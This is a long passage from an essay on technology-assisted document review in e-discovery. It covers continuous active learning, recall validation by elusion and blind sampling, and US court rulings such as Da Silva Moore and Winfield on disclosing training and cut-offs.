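For *(Beyond) Reasonable Doubt*, Jin and Salehi interviewed 17 people in American public defence between December 2022 and August 2023. They asked about software that the government uses to convict people, such as facial recognition, gunshot detectors and programs that interpret mixtures of several people's DNA. Public defenders commonly felt they had to scrutinise every piece of information against a client. One interviewee had asked a software company for its bug reports and learned that there were none. Another had found no study that tested a widely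 used gunshot detector in big cities, where tall buildings and traffic might cause errors.

The DNA programs contain a choice much like the cut-off in document review. They calculate a likelihood ratio,

$$LR = \frac{P(E \mid H_1)}{P(E \mid H_2)}$$

where $E$ is the DNA evidence and $H_1$ and $H_2$ are two accounts of who contributed to the mixture. $H_1$ might be that the defendant and two unknown people did, and $H_2$ that three unknown people did. An analyst at the laboratory enters both, along with an estimate of the number of contributors. Interviewees said that laboratories typically ran only the prosecution's hypotheses. The defence might want a hypothesis that includes the defendant's sibling, because siblings have similar DNA and the ratio could change a great deal. But asking the laboratory for another run could reveal the defence's strategy to the prosecution.

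Defenders met obstacles that the company's lawyer would not face. Police hid their use of facial recognition, and companies claimed that their code was a trade secret. One confidentiality agreement, read strictly, would have stopped an expert from telling the court about a fault without the company's permission. When defenders came close to a serious challenge, the prosecutor or the company often withdrew the evidence, or the prosecutor offered a better plea deal. This helped the client, but the defenders learned nothing about the software that they could use for the next client.

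These lawyers also relied on experts to decide what information to request, find flaws in the results and explain them to a jury. One interviewee said that having experts in the office made a "night and day" difference. Another had seen lawyers and analysts misunderstand each other, and thought a technically minded lawyer should act as a go-between. So a lawyer who relies on specialists can still be curious about the results, if she wants the specialists to find flaws.

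A defender wants to be able to contest the software's output because it may send her client to prison. The company's lawyer has much better access to her program but much less reason to look for its mistakes. Even with a strong motive, defence lawyers may see DNA evidence, assume the case is lost, and accept a plea deal without consulting an expert, according to some of Jin and Salehi's interviewees. Jin and Salehi recruited partly through their contacts in criminal defence, and several interviewees handled forensic questions for their offices, so the group was probably more inquisitive than most.

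### What legal experts said about new interfaces

More recent interviews also found some curiosity. For *Interface Design to Support Legal Reading and Writing*, Swoopes, Gu and Glassman (2025) interviewed 22 legal professionals, who averaged 16.5 years in the profession, and showed them three prototypes. Twenty of the participants used commercial AI assistants. One prototype helps people skim by fading the less important words while leaving the whole text on the page. The aim is for readers to notice a choice the software has made, judge it and recover if they disagree.

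Three participants immediately wanted to know how the prototype worked, including what it faded and why. Others were more interested in speed. One said the prototype was "basically sparing me from doing the first reading", though another warned that skimming makes mistakes more likely. Their habits with existing AI tools also varied. Some read a document themselves before asking a tool to confirm their understanding. One picked out the difficult passages first, then compared the tool's reading with their own. Another thought AI was the only way to double-check one's work "with no bias".

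Swoopes and colleagues studied reading and writing in general, not e-discovery, and their prototypes displayed computer science papers rather than legal documents. After the first session, they replaced hands-on use with a longer discussion. The interviews therefore show what people ask when a researcher demonstrates a tool and invites comments, which may be more than they would ask during a busy workday. The fading itself may also have prompted some of the questions, since a reader who sees a grey sentence can wonder why it is grey. The company's lawyer, looking at a folder of 9,000 emails, would see nothing to make her wonder about the brake email.

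### Features that someone has to open

If many lawyers don't look for the software's mistakes, a feature's benefit depends on how many of them use it. Suppose lawyers who use a "why not" query recover 60% of the relevant emails that the model scored too low. If only one lawyer in ten uses the query, the average recovery across similar cases is 6%. Researchers who told participants to use it would measure the 60%. They would also need to include the query in an ordinary review program and count how many lawyers use it unprompted.

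Designers could instead make the program raise the question. *Contestability on the Margins*, a study of decisions in public services, found that contesting a refusal was burdensome and that applicants might not succeed without support, so it also drew attention to procedures that prevent refusals. In one case, administrators had to ask about an applicant's circumstances before refusing the application. Similarly, a review program could show the lawyer twenty of the emails it was about to discard and wait for her to rule on each before preparing the production. A specialist could run the rest of the process and send her any further questions about what the request covers.

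This would catch some mistakes she would never have looked for. A random twenty would rarely include the brake email, so the program might need a second model to help choose the twenty. She could also click through them all in a minute, and she has little reason to take longer unless the other side or a judge later asks about those rulings.

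## Continuous active learning, which removes settings and tests results

A designer who expects lawyers to ignore extra features could remove controls instead. Grossman and Cormack did this with continuous active learning (CAL), their alternative to train-then-classify review. The lawyer marks documents, and the program makes nearly every other choice by fixed rules. Anyone who doubts the review can test what it found and missed without inspecting its settings.

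### Training that continues through the review

In the dismissal case, the company's lawyer would start with one relevant document, perhaps a memo recommending that the company dismiss the engineer. If she has none, the wording of the request can serve as a made-up example. The procedure that Cormack and Grossman (2015), in *Autonomy and Reliability of Continuous Active Learning for Technology-Assisted Review*, describe then comes down to five repeated steps:

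1. The program adds 100 random unread emails to the training set and provisionally treats them as irrelevant, because the model needs negative examples and most emails are irrelevant anyway.
2. It trains a model and takes the 100 emails out again.
3. It scores the unread emails and shows the lawyer the highest-scoring ones.
4. She marks each as relevant or not, and her marks join the training set.
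5. It makes the next batch about 10% larger and starts again.

The first batch has one email and the second has two, so her earliest marks affect the ranking almost immediately. She keeps reading until the batches contain few relevant emails.

In a train-then-classify review, someone has to decide when the model is good enough and set a cut-off score for what people read. CAL needs neither decision, because each model is used only to choose the next batch. The brake email's score of 0.38 would have no fixed consequence, and the lawyer would see the email once it outranked the other unread ones.

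This could happen even if she suspects nothing. Suppose she marks several plainer emails about who is "on the spring list to go" as relevant, and the weight on "list" rises from −0.9 to 0.5. The brake email's score rises from 0.38 to 0.71, and the email moves up the queue, although she has never seen it or asked why it scored low. Most of the features that Kluttz and colleagues proposed would help her only after she had found the email. But if none of the relevant emails she reads mentions a list, the brake email may still be far down the queue when she stops.

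### The 2014 comparison

Cormack and Grossman's *Evaluation of Machine-Learning Protocols for Technology-Assisted Review in Electronic Discovery* (2014) compared CAL with two methods that stop training before the main review. The training documents were a random sample in simple passive learning, while in simple active learning the program chose the documents it was least certain about.

They used four requests from the 2009 TREC Legal Track and four real legal matters, in which between 0.25% and 3.92% of the documents were relevant. Marks from earlier reviews, including their mistakes, stood in for the lawyer's decisions. They measured how many documents someone would have to read, including training documents, to reach 75% recall. The table gives the results in thousands of documents.

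| Task | CAL | Simple active, best training size | Simple active, 2,000 training documents | Simple passive, best training size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prepay deals | 6 | 7 | 237 | 56 |
| Accounting rule | 11 | 12 | 34 | 26 |
| Financial forecasts | 6 | 6 | 43 | 99 |
| Football | 11 | 13 | 55 | 35 |
| Matter A | 11 | 12 | 210 | 85 |
| Matter B | 8 | 10 | 119 | 20 |
| Matter C | 4 | 5 | 5 | 7 |
| Matter D | 18 | 18 | 60 | 37 |

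CAL beat passive learning on every task. Simple active learning came close when it had the best training size, but Cormack and Grossman found that size by consulting the answer key, which no real team has. In Matter A, stopping the training at 2,000 documents instead of the best size would have raised the number of documents to read from 12,000 to 210,000. A review manager has very little basis for choosing a setting like this, even though the choice can greatly change the workload.

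The choice of starting documents could matter just as much. With 1,000 random documents as its first training set, CAL needed 637,000 documents to reach 75% recall on the financial forecasts, because only two of the 1,000 were relevant. Using a simple keyword search to choose the starting documents avoided this failure.

The simulated reviewer always marked a given document the same way, as Cormack and Grossman acknowledge, whereas real reviewers get tired and change their minds. For the four real matters, a document counted as relevant only if the party had eventually produced it, so a method got no credit for finding relevant documents that the original review had missed. Cormack and Grossman also advocate the method that won, though they published their software so that others could repeat the test.

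### The case against configurability

The 2015 paper goes further and argues for removing the operator's discretion, partly because litigation is adversarial and the person searching may have "limited incentive to conduct the best possible search". If the company's lawyer can adjust the training size, the starting documents and the cut-off, she could try five combinations and keep the one whose results her client likes best. The engineer's lawyers would see only the final production. Cormack and Grossman had already suggested in 2014 that a requesting party might want to prohibit such choices because it distrusts the people making them.

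The other part is that a reviewer usually knows the subject of the case but not how to tune a search program. Cormack and Grossman also wanted a method that works nearly every time, since a good average doesn't help a lawyer whose own review fails.

They tested the five-step procedure, which they called Auto TAR, on 211 topics from legal, news and research collections. They tried three kinds of starting document: one found by a search, a randomly chosen relevant one, and one written from the topic description. On the football request, reaching 75% recall took 8,200 documents with the first kind and 8,000 with each of the others, compared with 9,400 for their earlier version of CAL. Across the topics, chance variation between runs was much larger than any systematic difference between the three, so the choice of starting document seems to matter little for this method. Judge Peck similarly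 wrote in *Rio Tinto v. Vale* (2015), in a passage that Grossman and Cormack quote, that the contents of the seed set are "much less significant" with CAL.

On a few topics the program found almost nothing beyond the starting document. Cormack and Grossman argue that the user would notice this and start again with another document or method. An obvious failure like this is better than a review that looks finished at 40% recall. But a partial failure would be harder to notice. A program that found every formal memo about the engineer but none of the managers' jokes about him would seem to be working well.

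Some choices are still built into Auto TAR. The tested version removed common stop words and ignored any word that occurred only once in the collection, such as a nickname that a manager used a single time. The lawyer could not change either rule. The rules can be defended because Cormack and Grossman tried them on 211 topics, which is more evidence than most review managers have for settings they choose in the middle of a case.

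Ahmadia and colleagues, most of whom work for a vendor, take the more common view that the best workflow depends on the characteristics of each case and collection. This may be true in hindsight, but Cormack and Grossman reply that they have found no situation in which somebody could have picked a better method than Auto TAR in advance. To justify a technical setting, its supporters would have to show that operators can make a good choice before they know the answer.

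### Later tests

A later TREC exercise let people try to improve on the automatic method. Teams could select documents automatically or with human help, and a simulated reviewer then marked them. Grossman, Cormack and Roegiest (2017), in *Automatic and Semi-Automatic Document Selection for Technology-Assisted Review*, report the 2016 scores for R-precision. This is the precision when the number of documents selected equals the number of relevant documents, which makes precision and recall equal. The fully automatic baseline scored 0.71, and the two efforts with human help scored 0.67 and 0.51. Grossman and colleagues looked for evidence that chance, inconsistent rule-following or disputed relevance marks had changed the ranking, and found none. Neither effort with human help improved on the baseline, but two attempts are too few to show that people can't do so.

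*Comparison of Tools and Methods for Technology-Assisted Review* (O'Halloran, McManus and colleagues, 2024) reports a test in a real Irish lawsuit over the collapse of an insurer. Ten barristers reviewed 169,000 documents for ten groups of requests. They used Grossman and Cormack's CAL software and a leading provider's program, both of which kept learning during the review. Each team reviewed its requests with both programs, leaving a gap between the two reviews to reduce the effect of memory. Grossman and Cormack's software did better on recall, precision, reading effort and cost per relevant document.

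This test was more realistic than the simulations because real lawyers worked on live documents. It was not independent, though, because Grossman and Cormack co-wrote the paper and the team wanted to convince the court that CAL would not produce worse results than the opponent's software. Both programs followed the same general method, so the difference may have come from details that the users could not see, and buyers can't rely on the label "continuous" alone.

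### Testing the result

O'Halloran and colleagues quote Judge Peck, who wrote that he might be "less interested in the science behind the 'black box'" than in whether it found the relevant documents. *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (Grossman and Cormack, 2021) makes a similar point by comparing the workings of a search algorithm to the biochemistry of a medicine, which a patient doesn't need to understand.

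But patients can rely on regulators to test medicines. Grossman writes in *Vetting and Validation of AI-Enabled Tools* that, as of January 2021, no organisation certified review tools or validation methods. A lawyer who doesn't inspect the process therefore has to rely heavily on published experiments and her own check of the finished review.

A common check is an elusion test, in which someone reads a random sample of the discarded documents. Take the earlier million-document case, with 10,000 relevant documents, and suppose the team stops after reading 20,000 and finding 7,500 of them. The other 980,000 documents contain 2,500 relevant ones, so the elusion is

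$$\frac{2{,}500}{980{,}000} \approx 0.26\%$$

The lawyer could truthfully tell a judge that more than 99.7% of the discarded documents were irrelevant, although the review had missed a quarter of the relevant material. Relevant documents are so rare in this collection that elusion, the share of discarded documents that are relevant, would have been only 1% if the team had thrown away all one million documents unread. Ahmadia and colleagues warn against treating elusion as the inverse of recall. The two have different denominators, since recall is the share of relevant documents that the review finds.

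Even a sample with no relevant documents can be misleading. Ahmadia and colleagues give a rule of thumb for such samples, which is that elusion is at most about 3 divided by the sample size, at 95% confidence. If a reader finds no relevant documents in a sample of 300 discarded ones, elusion could still be as high as 1%. In this case, that would mean the team had missed 9,800 relevant documents, more than it had found, and that recall was 43%.

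The team could instead take a random sample of the whole million, although, as before, only the relevant documents in it would help to estimate recall. A sample of 2,400, which practitioners often describe as having a margin of error of two percentage points, would contain only about 24 relevant documents. If the review had found 18 of them, the estimate would be 75%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 53% to 90%. Grossman and Cormack conclude that such a sample may reveal a major failure but cannot guarantee success.

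They add that researchers devised recall to compare search methods under identical conditions, not as the only test of when a particular search can stop. This is a reason to choose a method based on published trials and to use the final check mainly to catch serious failures.

### Blind validation

The person who marks the sample can also bias the result. Someone who knows that the program discarded a document may be more likely to call it irrelevant. Grossman and Cormack compare this to Clever Hans, a German horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to cues from people who knew the answer, and failed when the questioner didn't know it.

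Judge Gilbert's (2018) order in *In re Broiler Chicken Antitrust Litigation*, a price-fixing case against chicken producers, required a validation procedure designed to prevent this. He had appointed Grossman as special master to help resolve the parties' e-discovery disputes, as CloudNine reports, and she helped write the order. Under the order's protocol for software-assisted review, an expert on the case marks a mix of documents from three groups: those the reviewers marked relevant, those they read and rejected, and those the software left unread. The expert doesn't know which group a document came from or how anyone marked it before.

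An elusion test of unread documents cannot detect the readers' own mistakes, but this design can. Suppose that in the million-document case the readers mark 7,800 documents as relevant, of which 7,200 really are, and wrongly reject another 300 relevant ones. The software leaves 2,500 relevant documents unread as before, so the true recall is 72%. A blind sample might have these results:

| Group | Documents in group | Sampled | Expert marks relevant | Estimated relevant in group |
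|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marked relevant | 7,800 | 500 | 460 | 7,176 |
| Read and rejected | 12,200 | 500 | 12 | 293 |
| Never read | 980,000 | 2,000 | 5 | 2,450 |

The estimated recall is 7,176 divided by the total of 9,919, or 72%. But the last row is based on five documents. If the sample had happened to include three, the estimate would have been 80%, and with eight, 63%. Blind marking removes a source of bias but doesn't make a small sample more precise.

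The barristers' reviews in Ireland suggest that the choice of test matters in practice. O'Halloran and colleagues checked the provider's program with a similar blind sample and with the elusion test that the provider recommended. They found the recall estimates from the elusion test inconsistent and improbably high.

Ahmadia and colleagues also recommend a blind first pass, but they would then show the expert the original marks, let her reconsider any conflicts and log every change. She could correct real mistakes, such as skipping a page, but she could also talk herself into agreeing with her own team, so the log is essential.

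Cormack, Grossman and colleagues (2024), in *Unbiased Validation of Technology-Assisted Review for eDiscovery*, object that in litigation the same relevance decisions are often used to train the system, decide when to stop it and validate it. They propose two strategies that include blind assessments in the review and use them to estimate whether people reading the whole collection would have achieved better recall. A judge may find that comparison more useful than a figure of 72% alone, because courts accepted manual review for decades. The illustration comes from the same Irish lawsuit, and the same five people wrote the comparison of the two programs, so the two papers are not independent.

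### Relevance, stopping and adequate recall

CAL removes many of the technical choices that the company's lawyer could not have made well. It also gives her marks more influence, because they now determine both what the program learns and what she reads next. If she rejects the first few emails about other engineers, similar ones drop down the queue and she may never see them. A colleague who validates the review blind but reads relevance as narrowly as she does will reject them too. Like the control set earlier, the test then shows only whether the review followed her definition of relevance. The engineer's lawyers or a judge would have to challenge the definition.

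She can change her mind during the review, and Cormack and Grossman point out that CAL adapts readily to new interpretations of relevance. But the program chooses only from unmarked documents, so someone would still have to recheck the ones she had rejected.

She also has to decide when to stop. The Irish barristers stopped when fewer than 5% of the documents were relevant in three successive batches of 200. At $1.50 a document, as in the earlier cost example, a rate of 5% means paying $30 for each further relevant document. Grossman and Cormack suggest the simpler rule of stopping when the documents marked irrelevant outnumber the relevant ones by more than 1,000. Both rules are easy to follow and hard to manipulate, but like the F1 score, they don't depend on what the dispute is about. Cormack and Grossman say that what counts as "enough" is a legal question. CAL helps the lawyer answer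 it, because she can judge from the latest batches what further reading is likely to find and whether it matters to the case.

A percentage alone can't show whether recall is adequate. Experts disagree about relevance, so when a second expert independently judges the first one's selection, Grossman and Cormack would expect 65% recall and 65% precision to be close to the best possible result. A review that scores 70% in an independent blind test may therefore be better than one that scores 90% when its own team judges relevance. Grossman and Cormack also warn that this ceiling does not justify leaving out 35% of the relevant documents.

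The lawyer can learn more by reading the missed documents in the sample. In the blind test above, there were five among the documents nobody had read. Each represents about 490 others, so even one like the brake email would justify resuming the review. She could mark it relevant, and the program would start looking for similar documents.

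## Court disputes over training and stopping points

The engineer's lawyers would learn a lot from those five missed documents, but the company's team draws and reads the sample and may never show it to them. American judges disagree about how much of a predictive-coding review the other side may see. They have also had to decide who chooses the stopping point and when.

### Forty thousand documents for $200,000

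Judge Peck approved computer-assisted review in *Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe* in 2012. Five women had sued the advertising group Publicis and its American public-relations subsidiary, MSL, for discrimination, accusing them of paying and promoting women less than men. MSL had about three million emails to search. The two sides had agreed that MSL could use predictive coding but disagreed about how. Peck used a footnote to correct the many blogs that had reported he ordered its use.

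MSL wanted to train the program, rank the emails, and then review and produce only the top 40,000. This would cost $200,000 at $5 per document, on top of the roughly $350,000 that MSL had already spent or expected to spend on e-discovery. MSL proposed the 40,000 cutoff, about 1.3% of the collection, before anyone had seen a ranking. Peck rejected it as a "pig in a poke", meaning something bought without inspection.

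He reasoned that proportionality depends on results as well as costs. Suppose MSL finishes the training and samples the emails ranked just below 40,000. If 4% of them are relevant, each further relevant email costs $5/0.04, or $125, and a judge might well let MSL stop. If 40% are relevant, each one costs $12.50, and the next 10,000 emails contain about 4,000 of them. Either result is possible with a budget of $200,000, and nobody could have known in January 2012 which was closer to the truth.

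Looking at the results first could also help the side that pays for the search. In an article he quotes in the opinion, Peck imagined a collection in which the top-scoring 20% of documents contained 97% of the relevant ones. Reviewing 20% of MSL's collection, or 600,000 emails, would cost $3 million at MSL's price. A judge who saw results like these might decide that 97% was far more than the case needed.

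Peck also wanted to know whether the lawsuit would remain limited to five women or become a class action, and whether any relevant emails the program discarded would be "hot" or just more of the same. No curve could show either of these things. He wrote that missing one hot document might mean retraining the software, while missing several that added nothing might not matter.

The final protocol kept the number 40,000 but used it for a different purpose. If the last round of training returned more than 40,000 documents, MSL could ask the court to limit its review.

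### What the plaintiffs could see and change

MSL's senior lawyers first marked a random sample of 2,399 emails. They added the top fifty hits from each of a series of keyword searches, and agreed to mark another 4,000 documents found with the plaintiffs' own keywords. Up to seven rounds of training followed, each with at least 500 documents that the program had suggested. MSL could stop early if a round changed the predicted number of relevant documents by less than 5% and found no new hot documents. At the end, its lawyers would read a random sample of 2,399 discarded documents.

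The plaintiffs would receive every non-privileged document that MSL's lawyers read in these steps, along with the lawyers' marks, including documents marked irrelevant, which they had to return afterwards. They could dispute any mark, first with MSL and then before Peck. The plaintiffs also had a role in training the system. The parties added two issues to the coding scheme after MSL had finished the random sample, so the plaintiffs were to mark those 2,399 documents for the new issues, and MSL would enter their marks.

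Under a protocol like this, the engineer's lawyers would see the twelve emails about other engineers and the ten "irrelevant" marks. They could object before the model applied that reading to 400,000 emails. They would not be entitled to the company lawyer's reasons, because Peck thought counsel should have to disclose how they had marked the documents but not why.

The *Da Silva Moore* plaintiffs objected that the protocol protected MSL's lawyers if they certified an incomplete production, which Peck called a misreading of Rule 26(g). They also invoked the rules that keep unreliable expert evidence from a jury. Peck answered that those rules apply to evidence at trial, where the admissibility of each email would depend on the email itself and not on how MSL had found it.

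The plaintiffs had a stronger complaint, that the protocol contained no agreed standard of relevance. Peck thought the document requests already supplied one, and that the plaintiffs could object when they saw how MSL had marked the documents. He relied on Grossman and Cormack's finding that only about 5% of disagreements between reviewers involve close questions. But the same researchers attributed 31% of the misses they examined to differences of interpretation. The plaintiffs would also have had to infer MSL's reading of each request from its marks.

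The plaintiffs also pointed out that nobody had said how many relevant documents in the final sample of discards would count as a failure. They said that by leaving this open, the court was "simply kicking the can down the road." The objection had merit because a small number of relevant documents in the sample could imply a large number missed. With nearly three million discards, each relevant document in a sample of 2,399 would represent about 1,200 others, so finding six would give an estimate of around 7,400 missed documents. The parties would then dispute whether that result was acceptable, with MSL citing the six and the plaintiffs citing the 7,400, after MSL had already paid for the training.

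Peck replied that such questions are better decided "down the road", when there is real information. A pass mark fixed in advance, like the cut-off at 40,000, would be set without that information. But the protocol gave the plaintiffs five days to object to the results of the sample, and MSL didn't have to begin the expensive final review until the parties or the court had resolved the objections.

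The district judge upheld Peck's orders in April 2012, as eDiscovery Law's *District Court Judge Adopts Orders Approving Use of Predictive Coding* reports. The following month Peck put discovery on hold, according to Above the Law's *Predictive Coding Debate Rages On* (2012). Peck's opinion explains how he meant to settle where MSL should stop, but it contains no ruling on that point.

### When a court will open the process

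Five years later, a judge in the same court gave the requesting party much less. In *Winfield et al v. City of New York* (Parker, 2017), three Black applicants challenged the city's policy of reserving half the homes in some of its affordable-housing lotteries for people who already lived in the district, which they said perpetuated segregation. The city's lawyers started by reading documents one at a time. After the plaintiffs complained about the pace, Judge Parker told the city to use predictive coding. The plaintiffs then argued that the city's reviewers had read the requests too narrowly and had trained the software to do the same.

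They had some evidence, mostly by accident. The city had replaced some documents it considered irrelevant with blank "slip sheets", but a production error left the text of five readable. The city conceded that two of the five were "arguably responsive", and it had used both to train the software. Parker had also ordered the city to give her 80 documents that it was withholding as privileged. The city dropped the privilege claim for 15, then withheld them as irrelevant. Parker read the 15 and found that nearly all were relevant to some degree, though most only marginally.

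She was not persuaded that the process as a whole had failed. She reasoned that these were 20 documents out of 100,000, and that a few wrong marks were unlikely to have had much effect on a training set of more than 7,000. But 20 in 100,000 isn't an error rate, because the plaintiffs had never seen most of the other documents. And a few wrong marks are harmless if they were slips, but the plaintiffs alleged a narrow reading of the requests, which would have affected every similar document in the training set.

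Parker held that courts should not supervise a party's internal review, or let the other side investigate it, without good cause. Her examples were gross negligence in the review, failure to produce specific documents known or likely to exist, and other malfeasance. The plaintiffs had not shown anything like that, but she thought they had shown enough to suggest that human error might have left gaps, so she ordered a more limited remedy.

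The city had to hand over the 20 disputed documents and two random samples of documents it had classed as non-responsive. One sample had 300 documents from the housing department and the mayor's office, and the other had 100 from the planning department and a commissioner. Only the plaintiffs' lawyers and experts could see the samples. If they found relevant documents, the two sides were to discuss whether the software needed more training.

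So the plaintiffs could see the results after a modest showing, but to examine the process they had to show something close to misconduct. Parker refused to make the city reveal its cut-off or how many documents fell at each rank. She also refused to release the description of the process that the city had given her privately, treating it as work product, a lawyer's protected preparation for a lawsuit. She encouraged the city to share the ranking information voluntarily.

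Even if 1% of the discarded documents were relevant, a random sample of 100 would contain none of the relevant ones more than a third of the time. The plaintiffs had asked for documents just below the cut-off and for documents above it that the city's lawyers had rejected. Mistakes are likely to be more common in both groups. If 10% of the documents just below the cut-off were relevant, a sample of 100 from that group would contain about ten relevant ones. A random sample of all the discarded documents gives a better estimate of how much the city missed overall, but the plaintiffs needed the documents they had requested to argue that the cut-off was in the wrong place.

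The US District Court for the Southern District of California deferred to the producing party even more in *Hastings v. Ford Motor Co* (2021), which concerned search terms and custodians (the people whose files are searched) rather than predictive coding. The owner of a Ford truck with an allegedly defective engine wanted to specify both. The court said that the rules let him ask for information, and that it was Ford's job to find it or make a legitimate objection. It warned Ford that it could be sanctioned if it rejected his suggestions and lost material evidence through an unreasonable choice. It then ordered him and his lawyer to explain why they shouldn't pay Ford's costs of opposing the motion.

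The motion was unusually weak. The truck's owner wanted material on damages under a statute, though he had already dropped his claims under it, and he barely connected his demands to his document requests. A requesting party who could point to a specific missing email might have done better.

*Livingston et al v. City of Chicago* is closer to *Winfield*. Kim (2020) refused to make the city use the plaintiffs' preferred search method. The plaintiffs worried that the city's lawyers would train the software with wrong decisions. According to JD Supra's *The City of Chicago Employs TAR*, the court replied that uncertainty about responsiveness arises under any method. That is true, but software spreads a wrong reading much further than a single reviewer does.

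### The argument for leaving the method to the producing party

These courts drew on Principle 6 of the Sedona Conference, a legal research institute that publishes guidance on e-discovery. The principle holds that responding parties are "best situated to evaluate the procedures, methodologies, and technologies" for producing their own electronic files. The Sedona Conference's *TAR Case Law Primer, Second Edition* (2023), which covers decisions up to the end of 2022, found that courts generally defer to the producing party's choice of method unless the method is unreasonable or the production is deficient.

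Principle 6 is not a rule of court. In its *Order on ESI Protocol Disputes* (2024), the US District Court for the Northern District of California declined to make the parties restate it in their protocol or adopt it in the abstract. In *Klein v. Facebook*, the same court said it could not impose a particular TAR protocol, but it required any party that intended to use a TAR tool to say so.

The best argument for the principle is that it keeps responsibility for the search with the company's lawyer. She knows, or can find out, that the production manager uses nicknames and that the personnel department moved to a new email system in March, while the engineer's lawyers can only guess. She also signs the response and faces any sanctions. If the engineer's lawyers could dictate the training documents and the cut-off, she would be certifying a search she had not designed, and could blame them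 for what it missed.

Disclosure may also expose her thinking. In *Da Silva Moore*, MSL's lawyers tagged the relevant training documents by issue, such as pay, termination and pregnancy, and shared the tags. An opponent who studies a few thousand tags can see which documents a lawyer considers most important and which facts she connects with each claim. In the engineer's case, his lawyers might notice that she had marked every email about the spring list as important several months before any witness mentioned it. Parker cites an article in which John Facciola and Philip Favro argue that the training documents may deserve protection for this kind of reason.

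The documents marked irrelevant raise another problem, because discovery covers only relevant material. A random sample of the company's email would include messages about people's medical appointments, salary complaints and plans for unreleased products. Parker mentions a Nebraska court that observed that the rules do not require a party to disclose information irrelevant to any claim or defence. MSL voluntarily gave up this protection on condition that the documents be kept confidential and returned.

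Every disclosure gives the parties something else to argue about. Parker quotes *Rio Tinto v. Vale* warning against holding technology-assisted review to a higher standard than keywords or manual review, since parties may avoid the software if they expect to spend the savings on motions. In *Winfield*, the city estimated that the plaintiffs' extra search terms would require it to review 90,000 more documents, at a cost of $248,000. If a fight over the training set had cost half that, the city would have had much less reason to use predictive coding.

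Judges who favour openness have not always rejected these arguments. Peck cited Principle 6 in *Hyles v. New York City* (2016), which Parker relied on. Courts still disagree about how much a party must disclose about its training. In one product-liability case that Parker mentions, experts from both sides marked the training documents together. In another case, the judge encouraged disclosure of the training set but refused to order it.

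### Fair participation and unequal resources

Endo (2018), in *Technological Opacity & Procedural Injustice*, argues that this debate has focused too much on accuracy and cost, and that due process also includes a norm of participation. Litigants should be able to understand what is happening in their case and take part in it, and Endo thinks courts lose some legitimacy when litigants can't. Predictive coding threatens this norm even if the production is accurate, because it generally doesn't explain its results, let alone in terms of the legal issues.

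Endo illustrates this with a lawsuit much like the engineer's, in which one employee accuses a multinational company of discrimination. An average corporate worker sends or receives more than a hundred emails a day, so three supervisors can produce over 100,000 in a year. To check how the company searched them, the employee would have to hire an expert, whose fee could exceed the value of his claim. Otherwise he has to trust a search he can't examine. Endo suggests that courts have overlooked this problem because the early cases mostly involved parties who could afford experts. In *Rio Tinto*, for example, the two mining companies were each worth more than $25 billion.

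Endo wants judges to weigh the loss of participation explicitly, using a revised *Mathews v. Eldridge* test. In that 1976 case, the Supreme Court balanced the interest at stake against the burden of additional procedures, considering the risk of error and how much those procedures would reduce it. Under the revised test, a court might order more disclosure for a dismissed engineer than for a mining company.

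A defender of Principle 6 could reply that the requesting party never watched the other side's lawyers read paper files either. But the engineer's lawyer could understand that process without help. If she learned that nobody had opened the filing cabinet in the personnel office, she could explain to a judge why this mattered, but she would find it much harder to explain what was wrong with a weight of −0.9 on "list".

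Parker's good-cause requirement makes Endo's problem worse, because the producing party holds most of the evidence needed to show good cause. The *Winfield* plaintiffs got theirs through a production error and a separate dispute about privilege. In *City of Rockford et al. v. Mallinckrodt ARD Inc. et al*, the defendants offered to discuss more search terms if the plaintiffs reasonably believed that documents were missing, but the plaintiffs wanted a random sample of the discarded documents as a matter of course. The defendants' approach works well for a requesting party that already has evidence of missing documents, such as a leaked email, but a routine sample is much fairer to everyone else. The *Broiler Chicken* protocol provided for routine sampling by settling the validation procedure in advance.

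Even when the process is open, however, checking it costs money. Under the *Da Silva Moore* protocol, the plaintiffs could have received about 12,300 documents to check, not counting the hits from MSL's keywords: two samples of 2,399 each, 4,000 from their own keywords and seven rounds of 500. At one document a minute, a lawyer would need about 205 hours, which would cost $61,500 at $300 an hour. The plaintiffs also had to pay for their own consultants. A right to inspect all this would be worth very little to the engineer if he couldn't pay anyone to do it.

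Engstrom and Gelbach (2020), in *Legal Tech, Civil Procedure, and the Future of Adversarialism*, expect software to lower the cost of discovery, narrowing the cost gap between the parties and reducing fights about proportionality. But they think it could also widen the information gap between litigants who are "haves" and those who are "have nots". The cases here fit only part of this forecast. In *Winfield*, the city proposed predictive coding to make the extra searches affordable. This should have helped the plaintiffs, but they then spent their effort disputing a process they could not see.

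Engstrom and Gelbach also ask whether work product protection still makes sense when software does part of the lawyer's work. The doctrine comes from *Hickman v. Taylor*, a Supreme Court case in which Justice Jackson wrote that a lawyer should not rely on "wits borrowed from the adversary". The doctrine gives parties a reason to invest in good lawyers, since their opponents can't use the results for free. Engstrom and Gelbach wonder whether "borrowed bits" deserve the same treatment. In document review, a lawyer's notes on why an email matters clearly come from her own wits. But a machine counts how many documents scored between 0.4 and 0.5, and it's hard to see what strategy an opponent could learn from that number.

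The engineer would probably gain most from two disclosures that his lawyer can read without an expert: a sample of the discarded emails, and the marks on a few disputed groups, such as the emails about other engineers. These would not satisfy Endo completely, because neither explains how the program works. But she could use them to make an argument a judge would understand, and they would cost the company little.

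### What a log would change

Neither Peck nor Parker had to rule on a log kept by the review software. Suppose the company's program records every mark with a name and date, and every cut-off tried with the number of emails on each side of it. Eight months after the production, a former manager gives the engineer's lawyers a copy of the brake email. The lawyers now have a specific document that the company failed to produce, which is one of Parker's grounds for opening the process.

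Without a log, the company's lawyer would have to reconstruct the review from memory and a few status reports. A log would let her show that the low score came largely from correct marks on emails about stock. She could then correct the training and list the discarded emails that now pass the cut-off. The two sides might argue about thirty emails instead of the software's reliability.

The *Winfield* dispute could have been handled the same way. Parker had to guess whether a few wrong marks would have affected a training set of 7,000. With a log and a what-if test, the city could have corrected the five slip-sheeted documents, re-marked similar ones under the plaintiffs' broader reading and counted how many other documents were then classified differently. A count of twelve would have given Parker much better grounds for her conclusion, while 4,000 would have given the plaintiffs the good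 cause they needed.

The producing party has a reason not to keep the log, because the second answer is possible. The log might also show that the lawyer tried a cut-off of 0.35, saw the folder grow to 31,000 emails and went back to 0.5. She may have had a good reason, since reading 22,000 more emails at $1.50 each would cost $33,000. But the engineer's lawyers would say that she had the brake email in the folder and took it out again. If she had accepted the default without thinking about it, they would have had no such decision to attack.

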